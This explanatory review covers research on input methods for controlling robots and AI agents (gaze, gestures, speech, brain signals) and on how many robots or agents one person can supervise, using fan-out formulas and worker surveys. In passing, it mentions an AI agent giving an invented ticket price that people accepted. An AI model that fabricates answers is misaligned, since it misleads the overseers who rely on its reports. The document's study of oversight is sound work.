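| Gear set and screws | 26.17 | 16.28 | 9.89 | 0.035 |

People rated physical demand significantly lower with gaze than with the touchscreen on both jobs, and those who fastened screws also reported less effort. Mental demand, time pressure, frustration and the time people took did not differ significantly. Sixteen participants preferred gaze and 14 preferred the touchscreen. Some people who normally wore glasses disliked having to take them off for the eye tracker.

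### Does gaze help more when the task is harder?

Workload was lower with gaze by 7 points on the easier job and 9.9 points on the harder one, but only the reduction on the harder job was significant. Shahid and colleagues conclude from this that the choice of interface affects workload more as complexity increases. That does not follow, because a non-significant result does not mean there was no difference. To support their conclusion, the 9.9-point reduction would have to be reliably larger than the 7-point one.

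The published t values allow a rough test. A t value is the average difference divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the average would vary by chance), so we can work backward to the standard errors:

easier job: 7.00 ÷ 1.620 ≈ 4.32

harder job: 9.89 ÷ 2.329 ≈ 4.25

Different people did the two jobs, so the standard error of the gap between the two reductions is:

√(4.32² + 4.25²) ≈ 6.06

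The gap is 9.89 − 7.00 = 2.89 points, which gives t = 2.89 ÷ 6.06 ≈ 0.48, below the roughly 2.05 needed for significance with 30 people. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −9.5 to 15.3, so gaze might help much more on the harder job than on the easier one, or considerably less. An experiment of this design would need about 500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 2.9 points.

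The harder job also doesn't seem to have been much more demanding. Averaged over the two interfaces, workload was 20.9 on the easier job and 21.2 on the harder one.

A better experiment would have every participant do easy and hard tasks with both interfaces, and then test the interaction:

interaction = (touch − gaze on the hard task) − (touch − gaze on the easy task)

An interaction near zero between interface and task difficulty means the interface makes about the same difference on easy and hard tasks. This is compatible with the well-established finding that hard tasks are more demanding. *Understanding Workers’ Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025), a review of 46 studies of people working with collaborative robots, found that more complex tasks consistently raised workload. The increase could be the same with every interface,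 in which case task complexity would be no reason to choose one over another.

In *Voice CMS*, Wolny and Szczerbak (2025) tested an interaction of this kind, but they measured people's preferences, not their workload. Seven people updated the information a hotel's digital assistant gives guests, either by talking to the assistant or through a graphical interface. The nine tasks ranged from reporting a broken jacuzzi to changing a menu's dishes and prices.

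Nobody in Wolny and Szczerbak's study preferred the graphical interface for an easy task, but preferences shifted strongly toward it as the tasks got harder. Wolny and Szczerbak had expected people to prefer voice for the complex tasks, because they could simply say what had changed without sorting it into fields. But people found it difficult to convey intricate details aloud and to correct what the assistant had misheard. The direction of the shift is much better established than its size, because only seven people took part. People might also keep preferring voice for harder tasks if the system made fewer recognition errors.

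### Gaze when the robot does more of the work

Gaze reduced workload more in a recent experiment on collecting Moon rocks, but the robot also took over much of the job. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people operate a simulated robot arm in virtual reality. They steered the arm the whole way when using a joystick. With gaze, they looked at a rock and pressed a button to confirm, and the robot picked it up. They then chose where to put it in the same way.

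In some trials, participants also heard a spoken alert every 8 to 15 seconds, such as a warning of low oxygen, and had to respond by pressing the correct button.

| | Joystick | Gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload (raw NASA-TLX) | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| Time per rock | 47.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Average placement error, large target area | 7.5 cm | 6.3 cm |
| Average placement error, small target area | 2.4 cm | 4.1 cm |
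| Rocks placed successfully in the small area | 135 of 144 | 126 of 144 |

The difference in workload was statistically significant (p = 0.015). But as He and colleagues acknowledge, they tested the whole arrangement, including the robot's autonomy, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from gaze. People who picked a rock with a mouse and let the robot do the rest might have found the job just as easy.

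He and colleagues tested for interactions and found a clear one between control method and precision. Gaze was more accurate when the target area was large and less accurate when it was small. People using a joystick could keep adjusting the arm until they released the rock, but people using gaze could not adjust the position after confirming it. They suggest using gaze to choose the target and manual control for the last few centimeters.

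The alerts also slowed people down more with the joystick than with gaze (p = 0.043 for the interaction). When the target area was large, for example, emergency alerts increased the time per rock by 20 percent with the joystick and 7 percent with gaze. This fits multiple resource theory, since continuous steering competes with choosing and making another response. But participants rated the workload of each control method only once, after all the trials, so the experiment can't show whether gaze saves more effort when the task is harder.

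### Hand gestures and tired arms

Hand gestures have done poorly in several comparisons, even though pointing to where a robot should go seems easier than finding the place on a map. In *Comparative Evaluation of an XR Pen-based Control Interface for Semi-Autonomous Mobile Robot* (Torck, Tornberg and colleagues, 2026), ten people sent a robot to furniture in three rooms of a mock home. They either clicked on a computer map or wore a headset and pointed at the floor with a handheld controller, a pen or a bare hand.

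| | Computer map | Controllers | Pen | Bare hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload (raw NASA-TLX) | 25.6 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| Frustration (0 to 20) | 5.1 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

Workload was significantly higher with bare hands than with the map (p = 0.044) or the controllers (p = 0.027). The results for the pen are less reliable because the headset sometimes stopped tracking the pen.

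People pointed in much the same way with the controllers and with their hands, so pointing alone does not explain the extra workload. The main difference was that they selected by pressing a button on the controller, but by pinching thumb and finger together with a bare hand. A relaxed hand looks a lot like a pinch and naturally points at the floor, so the headset often detected unintended pinches and sent the robot toward the participant's feet. People learned to hold their fingers stretched out to prevent this. They had no cancel command, so they could only replace a wrong destination with a new one. Several rested their arms while pointing with the pen or by hand.

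Torck and colleagues also tested whether the best method depended on the robot's destination. They found no significant interaction between method and destination for the time to the first selection (p = 0.067) or for the whole task (p = 0.144), but ten people are too few to rule one out.

A language model can interpret more kinds of gesture, but people still have to make them. *GestLLM* (Kobzarev, Lykov and Tsetserukou, 2025) compared such a system with a gamepad for moving a robot arm. Participants rated gestures as more physically demanding (17.4 against 6.8) and more mentally demanding (44.3 against 37.1). The paper emphasizes that gestures scored lower on effort and frustration, but the differences were only about one point each. It reports neither a statistical test nor the number of participants.

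Gestures look more promising for jobs where people can't touch the robot. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks by pushing the arm through the movements, using a joystick or making hand gestures. The robot then repeated what it had recorded.

| Successful repetitions | Pushing the arm | Joystick | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
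| Pick up a peg | 88% | 99% | 93% |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Wrap a cable | 58% | 53% | 49% |

All eight participants found pushing the arm easiest, and they rated it lowest for mental demand, effort and frustration. Gestures did better than pushing only on the simplest task. Gestures caused the most trouble when people had to turn the gripper precisely, partly because the sensor lost track of their hands.

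Vanc and colleagues had a good way to prevent unintended movements. The robot followed a person's hand only while the hand was closed, so people could open it and move their arm to a more comfortable position without moving the robot.

### Why speech wins in some experiments and loses in others

In an early experiment by Draper and colleagues (2003), pilots flew a simulated drone by hand while entering data, either by voice or by pressing keys to work through menus. When they used voice, data entry took about 40 percent less time, and they made fewer entry errors and flew better.

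By contrast, speech came last in a weld-inspection experiment. Chojecki, Strazdas and colleagues (2023, *Assessing the Value of Multimodal Interfaces*) had 22 students and staff record defects on a metal car frame using buttons projected onto a table, buttons projected onto the frame, spoken commands, or any mixture of the three. Each person recorded 30 defects in each condition.

Participants ranked the mixture first, with an average rank of 1.45, and the table buttons second. Speech ranked last, though not significantly behind the buttons on the frame. They found speech the least physically demanding but significantly more frustrating than the mixture.

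Draper's pilots were using their hands and eyes to fly, and voice commands spared them a series of menus. The weld inspectors had nothing to steer, and the table buttons were large and within easy reach. Multiple resource theory predicts that speech will help the pilots more. In *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles*, Baber, Morin and colleagues (2011) found that people using a gamepad tended to issue fewer commands when they had more vehicles to control. A second channel could be useful in such situations.

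People who dislike speech as their only option may still want it available. When Chojecki's participants could choose freely among methods, they gave 24 percent of their commands by voice, and only three of the 22 kept to a single method. They were also faster when free to choose than with speech alone. Everyone did the free-choice condition last, so practice may have helped, although the researchers found no significant effect of order on completion time.

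Abich and Barber (2017) compared speech, gesture and the two together for commanding a robot teammate, and participants preferred speech alone. Combining channels probably helps more when people can pick whichever suits the moment than when they have to speak and gesture for the same command.

### Remembering commands and checking what the machine understood

A menu lists what people can ask for, but with speech and gestures they have to remember it. Chojecki's participants had to memorize the voice commands. The researchers also considered using hand gestures for the whole workflow, but could not find enough that were simple and easy to remember. People also have to remember what unlabeled buttons do, and many of Torck's participants forgot which one on the pen made a selection. With a language model that accepts ordinary speech, people don't need exact phrases, but they still have to know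 what the machine can do.

Recognition errors add to the work. In a test before the weld experiment, the software recognized 82 percent of spoken commands. If errors are independent, the chance that five commands in a row all work the first time is:

0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37

On average, people would need 5 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 6.1 attempts to get five commands through. They would therefore have to repeat more commands in a longer job, even if the commands don't get harder.

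An ignored command is usually easy to notice, because nothing happens. A misunderstood command can do more harm, as when Torck's robot set off toward the participant. Designers can reduce unintended commands by requiring stronger evidence of intent, but this takes more time or effort. The tradeoff is clearest with gaze, because people look at many things they don't want to select, which researchers call the Midas touch problem. Shahid and colleagues required a steady look, which makes each selection slower. A system by He and colleagues required a button press, which occupies a hand.

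Machines can also have difficulty detecting when a spoken command has ended. *Voice interaction under cognitive load* (2026) tested ways to signal the end with people supervising a simulated automated car. Snapping their fingers to end a command gave them more precise control without interfering more with supervision. Holding a vowel for as long as an adjustment should continue was too demanding.

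A machine can also repeat a command back before acting on it. Wolny and Szczerbak's hotel assistant summarized what it had understood after each new piece of information and asked for approval at the end. Participants wanted these summaries but found some mistakes hard to catch by ear, such as "8.20" in place of "8-20". Entries that took more summaries were no more accurate. Several participants suggested speaking to the assistant while reading its summary on a screen. That would combine the easier way to give information with the easier way to check it, but the experiment did not test it.

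Requiring users to confirm every action would probably cause approval fatigue, as permission prompts do. It makes more sense to ask only before actions that are hard to undo and to provide a quick cancel command for the rest. Some of Torck's more experienced participants asked for this.

### Errors that typing and dictation introduce

People who command AI agents by voice often use dictation software that tidies up their words before the agent receives them. Suppose an overseer says, "Compare the annual and daily tickets, um, for two adults and a five-year-old, and we'd go maybe four times." The software might shorten this to "Compare annual and daily ticket prices for a family," which omits the child's age and the number of visits. The agent could answer the shortened request correctly and still give the overseer the wrong comparison. The overseer would probably blame the agent unless they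 reread what the software had sent.

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, measured how much typing errors, transcribed speech and rewriting by dictation tools affect AI models' answers. They altered questions from six standard tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge to imitate each of these, then had five models answer the original and altered versions.

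Typing errors reduced accuracy by an average of 3 percent relative to the original questions, while the main kinds of transcribed and rewritten speech reduced it by 9.7 percent. Compressing a spoken question into concise text was by far the most harmful change, cutting accuracy by 24 percent. Compression changed the meaning of some questions, but accuracy still fell by about 15 percent on the rest. Hesitations such as "um" were a smaller problem, and deleting them from a conversational transcript did not restore accuracy.

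The gap between speech and typing appeared only when the model had to work out an answer in mathematics or code, not on multiple-choice questions. Instructing an agent is more like the mathematics and code tasks, since the agent has to make a plan from what the person said.

Letting a model reason before answering helped with typing errors far more than with speech. Hu and colleagues tested this with one model on 164 mathematics problems:

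| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letters | 7.3 | No measurable loss |
| Neighboring keys pressed by mistake | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Conversational speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Speech compressed into concise text | 27.0 | 33.5 |

A model can usually infer the intended word from a misspelling, but it cannot infer a number or condition that a dictation tool has dropped.

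Despite the title, Hu and colleagues tested single questions and no agents. The five models were small, and a language model generated the "speech" from written text, so the results do not include errors from real voices and microphones. The average gap between typing and speech also depends on how many typing errors the researchers added. Models coped well when about one word in eight contained an error, but accuracy on one mathematics test fell by 30 points or more when every word did. The warning about rewriting is more useful than the averages, because a dictation tool can show people the rewritten text before sending it.

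### What these experiments count as an error

An input modality can cause errors, and it can also affect whether people notice errors the machine makes by itself. The experiments on robots and assistants almost all measured the first of these:

| Experiment | Errors the researchers recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shahid and colleagues | Selecting the wrong part | Negligible |
| He and colleagues | Misplacing rocks; pressing the wrong button after an alert | More misplaced rocks with gaze on small targets; no difference in responses to alerts |
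| Torck and colleagues | None directly, but they counted destinations sent | 4.6 per trial with the map and 11.0 with bare hands; the four methods did not differ significantly |
| Chojecki and colleagues | Wrong inputs; inputs that took over five seconds | Under 1% wrong; 8.4% slow with speech and 2.7% with the mixture |
| Wolny and Szczerbak | Poor quality of the finished entry, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 4.4 by voice and 4.5 with the graphical interface |

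None of these results measures how often people notice the machine's mistakes. Chojecki and colleagues deliberately left out the search for bad welds and told participants what to record. The alerts in the lunar experiment come closest, but participants didn't have to search for them, and they were unrelated to whether the robot was working properly.

Lower workload could help people notice more by leaving them with spare capacity, but workload may also be lower because they are watching less. In the lunar experiment, people spent 32 percent of their time looking at the robot's gripper when they steered it and 8 percent when they used gaze. With gaze, they looked more at the platform where the rock would go, so they might be quicker to see a badly placed rock and slower to see one slipping from the gripper. To find out, researchers would have to make the robot fail in both ways and count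 how many failures people caught with each method.

### Correcting a robot with brain and muscle signals

When people see a mistake, their brains produce a distinctive electrical response called an error-related potential. Sensors on the scalp can pick it up within a fraction of a second, before the person has said or pressed anything. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have used it to correct robots.

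In a 2018 experiment, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues at MIT had seven people watch a robot choose one of three targets for a drill. The system monitored their brain activity for signs that they had noticed a wrong choice. Muscle sensors on the forearm let them redirect the robot to another target by gesturing left or right. None of the seven had trained the system on their own signals beforehand.

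The robot chose correctly 70 percent of the time by itself and more than 97 percent of the time with a person supervising it. Out of 100 choices, 30 would have been wrong without supervision and fewer than 3 were wrong with it, so people and system together removed at least nine tenths of the errors:

(97 − 70) ÷ 30 = 0.90

This figure describes the whole system, not just how accurately it read people's brain signals, because people could also correct the robot with a gesture when the system missed the signal. An experiment that let people use the same gestures with and without the brain sensors would show how much the sensors add.

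The task was also well suited to the method. The robot made one visible choice at a known moment, the right answer was obvious, and nearly a third of its choices were wrong. Someone reading an agent's trace may come across an error at any point, so there would be no known moment at which to check their brain activity. If errors were rare, most of the system's alarms could also be false.

More fundamentally, the brain responds this way only to an error the person has perceived. Brain signals could shorten the time between seeing a mistake and stopping the machine, and might catch cases where someone sees a problem but hesitates to act. But they would not have helped the people who accepted an agent's invented ticket price because it looked reasonable.

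Later work has made more progress on commands than on detecting errors. In 2020, DelPreto and Rus used muscle and motion sensors on the arm, without brain signals, to steer a drone through hoops. The drone responded correctly to 82 percent of more than 1,500 gestures. Torck and colleagues also cite a 2024 system by Xu and colleagues that combines brain signals with eye tracking to let one person choose a robot group's formation.

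## Supervising several agents or robots at once

A person overseeing a robot that needs only occasional commands has time to look after others. More than 20 years ago, robotics researchers worked out a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can oversee. People who run several AI agents at once now face the same question.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, treat human attention as the scarce resource. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out (FO), the number of robots one person can supervise, is then:

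FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose an AI agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. The person spends 2 minutes on the first agent and 10 minutes on the other five, then returns to the first just as it needs help again. If careful checking raises the attention each agent needs to 5 minutes, fan-out falls to 3.

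A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can be left alone for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for hours, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person gains nothing.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, put simulated robots in random places and timed how long each could run before it got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use, because people steered robots away from dead ends early and gave short, safe goals to robots they did not trust. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the overseer, and someone who trusts an agent too much will appear to have a high fan-out.

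### Robots that wait for attention

The formula assumes that the person attends to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a robot spends waiting (WT), either because the person is busy with another robot or because the person has not noticed the problem:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

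With an average wait of 3 minutes, the earlier examples change as follows:

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 2 min | 0 | 6 |
| 10 min | 2 min | 3 min | 3 |
| 10 min | 5 min | 0 | 3 |
| 10 min | 5 min | 3 min | 2.25 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment where 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, but people had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Once a person turned to a drone with a problem, solving it took 82 seconds on average. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the person dealt with another one, and 264 seconds because the person had not noticed the problem. Typically, someone forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger zone.

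Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36 percent even when the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds.

One version of the software pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. The evidence that problems went unnoticed for long periods is more convincing. Cummings and Mitchell may have underestimated those periods, because they counted a problem as unnoticed only while the person was doing nothing else.

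The corrected formula gives a rough upper limit, because it counts each minute a drone waits unnoticed as a minute of the person's work, even though the wait takes none of the person's time. Waiting and interaction times also tend to grow with the number of robots. If each additional agent in the first example adds 15 seconds to every interaction, because the person has more to keep track of, interactions take 3 minutes with five agents. The original formula then gives a fan-out of 4.3, so five agents are too many, although the first calculation gave a limit of six.

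### Where the interface makes a difference

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: seeing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a small part of that time when one person controls several robots. If that is also true of AI agents, the choice between typing and speaking will have little effect on fan-out, the number of agents one person can control at once.

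Suppose an agent needs 2 minutes of a person's time, including 15 seconds to give the command and 60 seconds to find out what the agent has been doing. A command method twice as fast raises fan-out from 6 to 6.3, while a report the person can understand in half the time raises it to 7.7. An audible alert instead shortens the time before the person notices that an agent needs help.

Software can also choose which robot the person should look at next. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a guard watching security cameras. Showing each camera in turn takes no effort, but the guard may be looking at the wrong one when an intruder appears. Showing the camera with the most movement works better, except in a storm, when the guard sees only waving trees. Similarly, software that always directs the person to the robot making the least progress may keep returning to one with a broken wheel.

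Even when the next robot is well chosen, the person switching to it has to remember its goal, its surroundings and what it has already tried. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this switching limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become. Letting software choose the robot might slow switching, because the person does not know why it picked that one. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure switching time separately, because their software recorded when a person selected a drone but not when the person had understood its situation.

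### Why a high fan-out can mean more missed errors

Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep working, not how many mistakes the person misses. Someone who approves each agent's work after a 30-second glance has a fan-out of 21 in the example above. Quick, careless checking raises fan-out because the formula counts only the time a check takes.

In a hypothetical comparison, one overseer checks each result for 5 minutes and catches 80 percent of the errors, while another takes 2 minutes and catches 40 percent. One result in ten is wrong. After ten hours:

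| | Careful overseer | Quick overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents supervised | 3 | 6 |
| Results checked | 120 | 300 |
| Wrong results | 12 | 30 |
| Errors missed | 2.4 | 18 |

The quick overseer gets through two and a half times as much work but misses more than seven times as many errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which the formula does not include.

Neglect time can also hide errors. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that looks effective because it is quickly approaching its target, but is heading into a dead end and will have to turn back. Similarly, an AI agent that has misunderstood its task can produce tidy work for an hour. If neglect time is measured by activity, the agent's is long, even though it needed help in the first minute.

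### Experiments with more robots

Adding robots helps only up to a point. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), people controlled 4, 8 or 12 robots in a simulated search for disaster victims. When they had to both steer the robots and look for victims, they did best with eight. Workload rose with each increase in team size, while each robot contributed less. Too many robots therefore make the whole search worse, whereas the basic formula would suggest that a person simply leaves the extra ones idle.

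In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) concluded from an experiment that steering was the task that limited how many robots people could supervise. They recommended automating steering and leaving people to find the targets.

*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) only partly supports this advice. The researchers gave people a software agent that planned routes for a team of ground robots. Missions took about 13 percent less time with the agent's help, but people did not find significantly more targets. They may have used the time saved to finish sooner rather than search more carefully.

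Thirty people supervised either four or eight robots. Those with eight found significantly fewer targets and reported a higher workload. Another account of the research, also titled *Roboleader*, reports that the group with eight robots had worse situation awareness too. People with better spatial ability found more targets, and those who were better at controlling their attention reported less workload, so a single fan-out figure will not suit everyone.

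Workload may also depend on how many robots a person was supervising a moment earlier. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes two online studies with 34 people, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones flying together. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to name its color and rate their workload.

When the number of drones changed by only two from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly changed. Increases of eight or more lowered accuracy, while decreases of that size improved it. After a small decrease, people tended to rate their workload higher than if the number had stayed the same throughout, as though some of the earlier strain remained. After a small increase, they rated it the same or lower. These differences in workload faded with larger changes.

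Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps in the number of drones would move workload further from its usual level for that number. Larger jumps moved it less, but they still count this as support for their prediction, arguing that a large jump shocks people into a mental reset. A simpler explanation for the results after small changes is that people started from their previous rating and adjusted it too little. The suggestion that designers could use large changes to "shock" overseers also needs caution, because large increases made people less accurate.

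All of these experiments measured how well people found things in the robots' surroundings or kept track of the robots, not how often people noticed that a robot had made a wrong decision. Hunt's participants also knew that a drone would vanish in every clip, which makes the disappearance much easier to notice than a rare failure.

### Virtual and mixed reality

Immersive displays might make several robots easier to follow, because a person can see where the robots are without combining a map, camera pictures and tables of numbers. In *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues (2017) had 24 people watch recorded missions in which two drones looked for fires and intruders. Each person watched one mission on an ordinary screen and another in virtual reality, where they could move among the drones. The researchers stopped each mission twice,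 blanked the display and asked ten questions, such as where the drones were and what they would do next.

People scored 16.4 on average with virtual reality and 14.6 with the screen (p = 0.042). Their NASA-TLX workload was about 22 percent lower with virtual reality (p = 0.0225), mainly because they reported less effort and frustration and rated their own performance higher. The virtual reality version also had drone sounds and vibrating controllers, so the benefit may not have come from the visuals alone.

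Half of the displays also had attention cues that highlighted the more important drone and warned of danger. The cues made no significant difference, though average workload was slightly higher with them. People may have needed more practice to understand the cues. They watched the missions without giving commands, and Roldán and colleagues did not count the events that people missed.

Mixed reality, which places virtual objects in a view of the real room, had less effect on workload in a more recent experiment. Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025, *HORUS*) asked 20 people to use two real robots to find five markers in a corridor and its offices. Ten used HORUS, a headset display with a miniature map on which they could set destinations for the robots. The other ten also wore a headset but drove the robots by hand, using the camera picture.

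| | HORUS | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8 min 42 s | 11 min 17 s |
| Overall workload (1 to 5) | 2.43 | 2.48 |
| Mental demand | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Frustration | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Overall workload was almost the same because HORUS users reported less frustration but more mental demand. Adekoya and colleagues report that the difference in frustration was statistically significant (p = 0.04). However, the averages and standard deviations they publish give a weaker result:

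t = (2.5 − 1.6) ÷ √((0.70² + 1.43²) ÷ 10) ≈ 1.79

With 20 people, this corresponds to a p value of about 0.09, which is not significant by the usual standard.

The time saved is much clearer, but mixed reality may explain little of it, because only the HORUS group's robots could drive to a destination by themselves. A robot that someone has to steer continuously has a neglect time near zero and a fan-out near one. As expected from the formula, people who drove by hand often used one robot at a time, while HORUS users sent the two robots to different areas. To isolate the effect of the display, both groups would need equally capable robots. The software also recognized the markers automatically, so the experiment did not test whether people noticed more.

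### What workers say about overseeing AI

The most widely reported evidence on overseeing several AI systems is a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, presented the survey in the *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, and researchers at the University of California, Riverside, did most of the work.

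Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. Workers said they were more productive with up to three AI tools, but their reported productivity fell steeply at four or more.

In the same survey, 14 percent of people who used AI said they had experienced "brain fry," defined as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's cognitive capacity. The workers most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

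These figures are self-reported, and the survey shows only that heavy oversight and fatigue are correlated. People with demanding jobs may take on more AI tools and would be tired anyway. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their own fatigue to answer the question about brain fry, which doesn't separate using AI from overseeing it. Some respondents said they made more small mistakes, but nobody checked their work.

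The limit of three tools is not a fan-out of three, because someone can run ten agents in a single coding tool or use four tools that need hardly any attention. Rogelberg's example of heavy oversight is reading and interpreting text written by a language model, as opposed to letting an agent do administrative tasks. The survey may therefore reflect the strain of reading AI-written text as much as the strain of supervising agents.

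### Several coding agents in parallel

Programmers who run several agents describe a similar strain. Francesco Bonacci, who founded Cua AI, calls it "vibe coding paralysis." In the post that Rogelberg quotes, he describes starting more and more projects because the agents make it possible, and ending up with a pile of unfinished work he can't make sense of. He attributes this to fragmented attention. This is one person's account, and few published studies, if any, have measured how switching between coding agents affects review time and missed errors.

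The fan-out formula can at least show how long agents would have to work alone. In the last of the Magentic-UI studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people took about four minutes to find an error in a finished web task. If every check takes four minutes, someone who wants to keep six agents busy needs each one to work alone for 5 × 4 = 20 minutes while they check the other five. People in that study missed nearly half of the wrong answers, even without the competing tasks that made monitoring poor in the cockpit experiments.

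Many developers give their agents small tasks, which also means more switching. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes, and the person then takes 5 minutes to review the result and another minute to recall the task. Fan-out is 10 ÷ 6 + 1, or about 2.7. If the developer divides the task into five equal parts, the agent works for 2 minutes at a time and each review takes 1 minute, but recalling the task may still take a minute. Fan-out then falls to 2 ÷ 2 + 1 = 2. A display that reminds the person of the goal and the last decision would help most when work is divided this way, because the person has to recall the task five times instead of once.

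A coding agent that has finished its task can wait until the afternoon without doing harm, whereas a drone that waits may fly into danger. An overseer of coding agents can therefore let finished work pile up and review it without interruption. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied a technology company with 200 employees, similarly advise people to keep their work with AI tools to a set part of the day. Delaying review is safe only if the agent has stopped, because a coding agent, unlike a drone, will build more work on top of a mistake if it carries on.

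The formula also assumes that the robots work independently. Agents working on the same software can each write code that works on its own but is incompatible with the others' code, for example if one stores prices in euros and another in cents. Three agents make three pairs whose work could conflict, and six agents make 15. Doubling the number of agents can therefore more than double the checking, even if each agent's work is as easy to review as before.

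An experiment could measure how many agents a person can oversee by randomly assigning developers one, three or six agents and planting errors, some within one agent's code and others in how two agents' code works together. Researchers would then count the errors left in the finished software. The number of agents a person can oversee may be well below the number they can keep busy.
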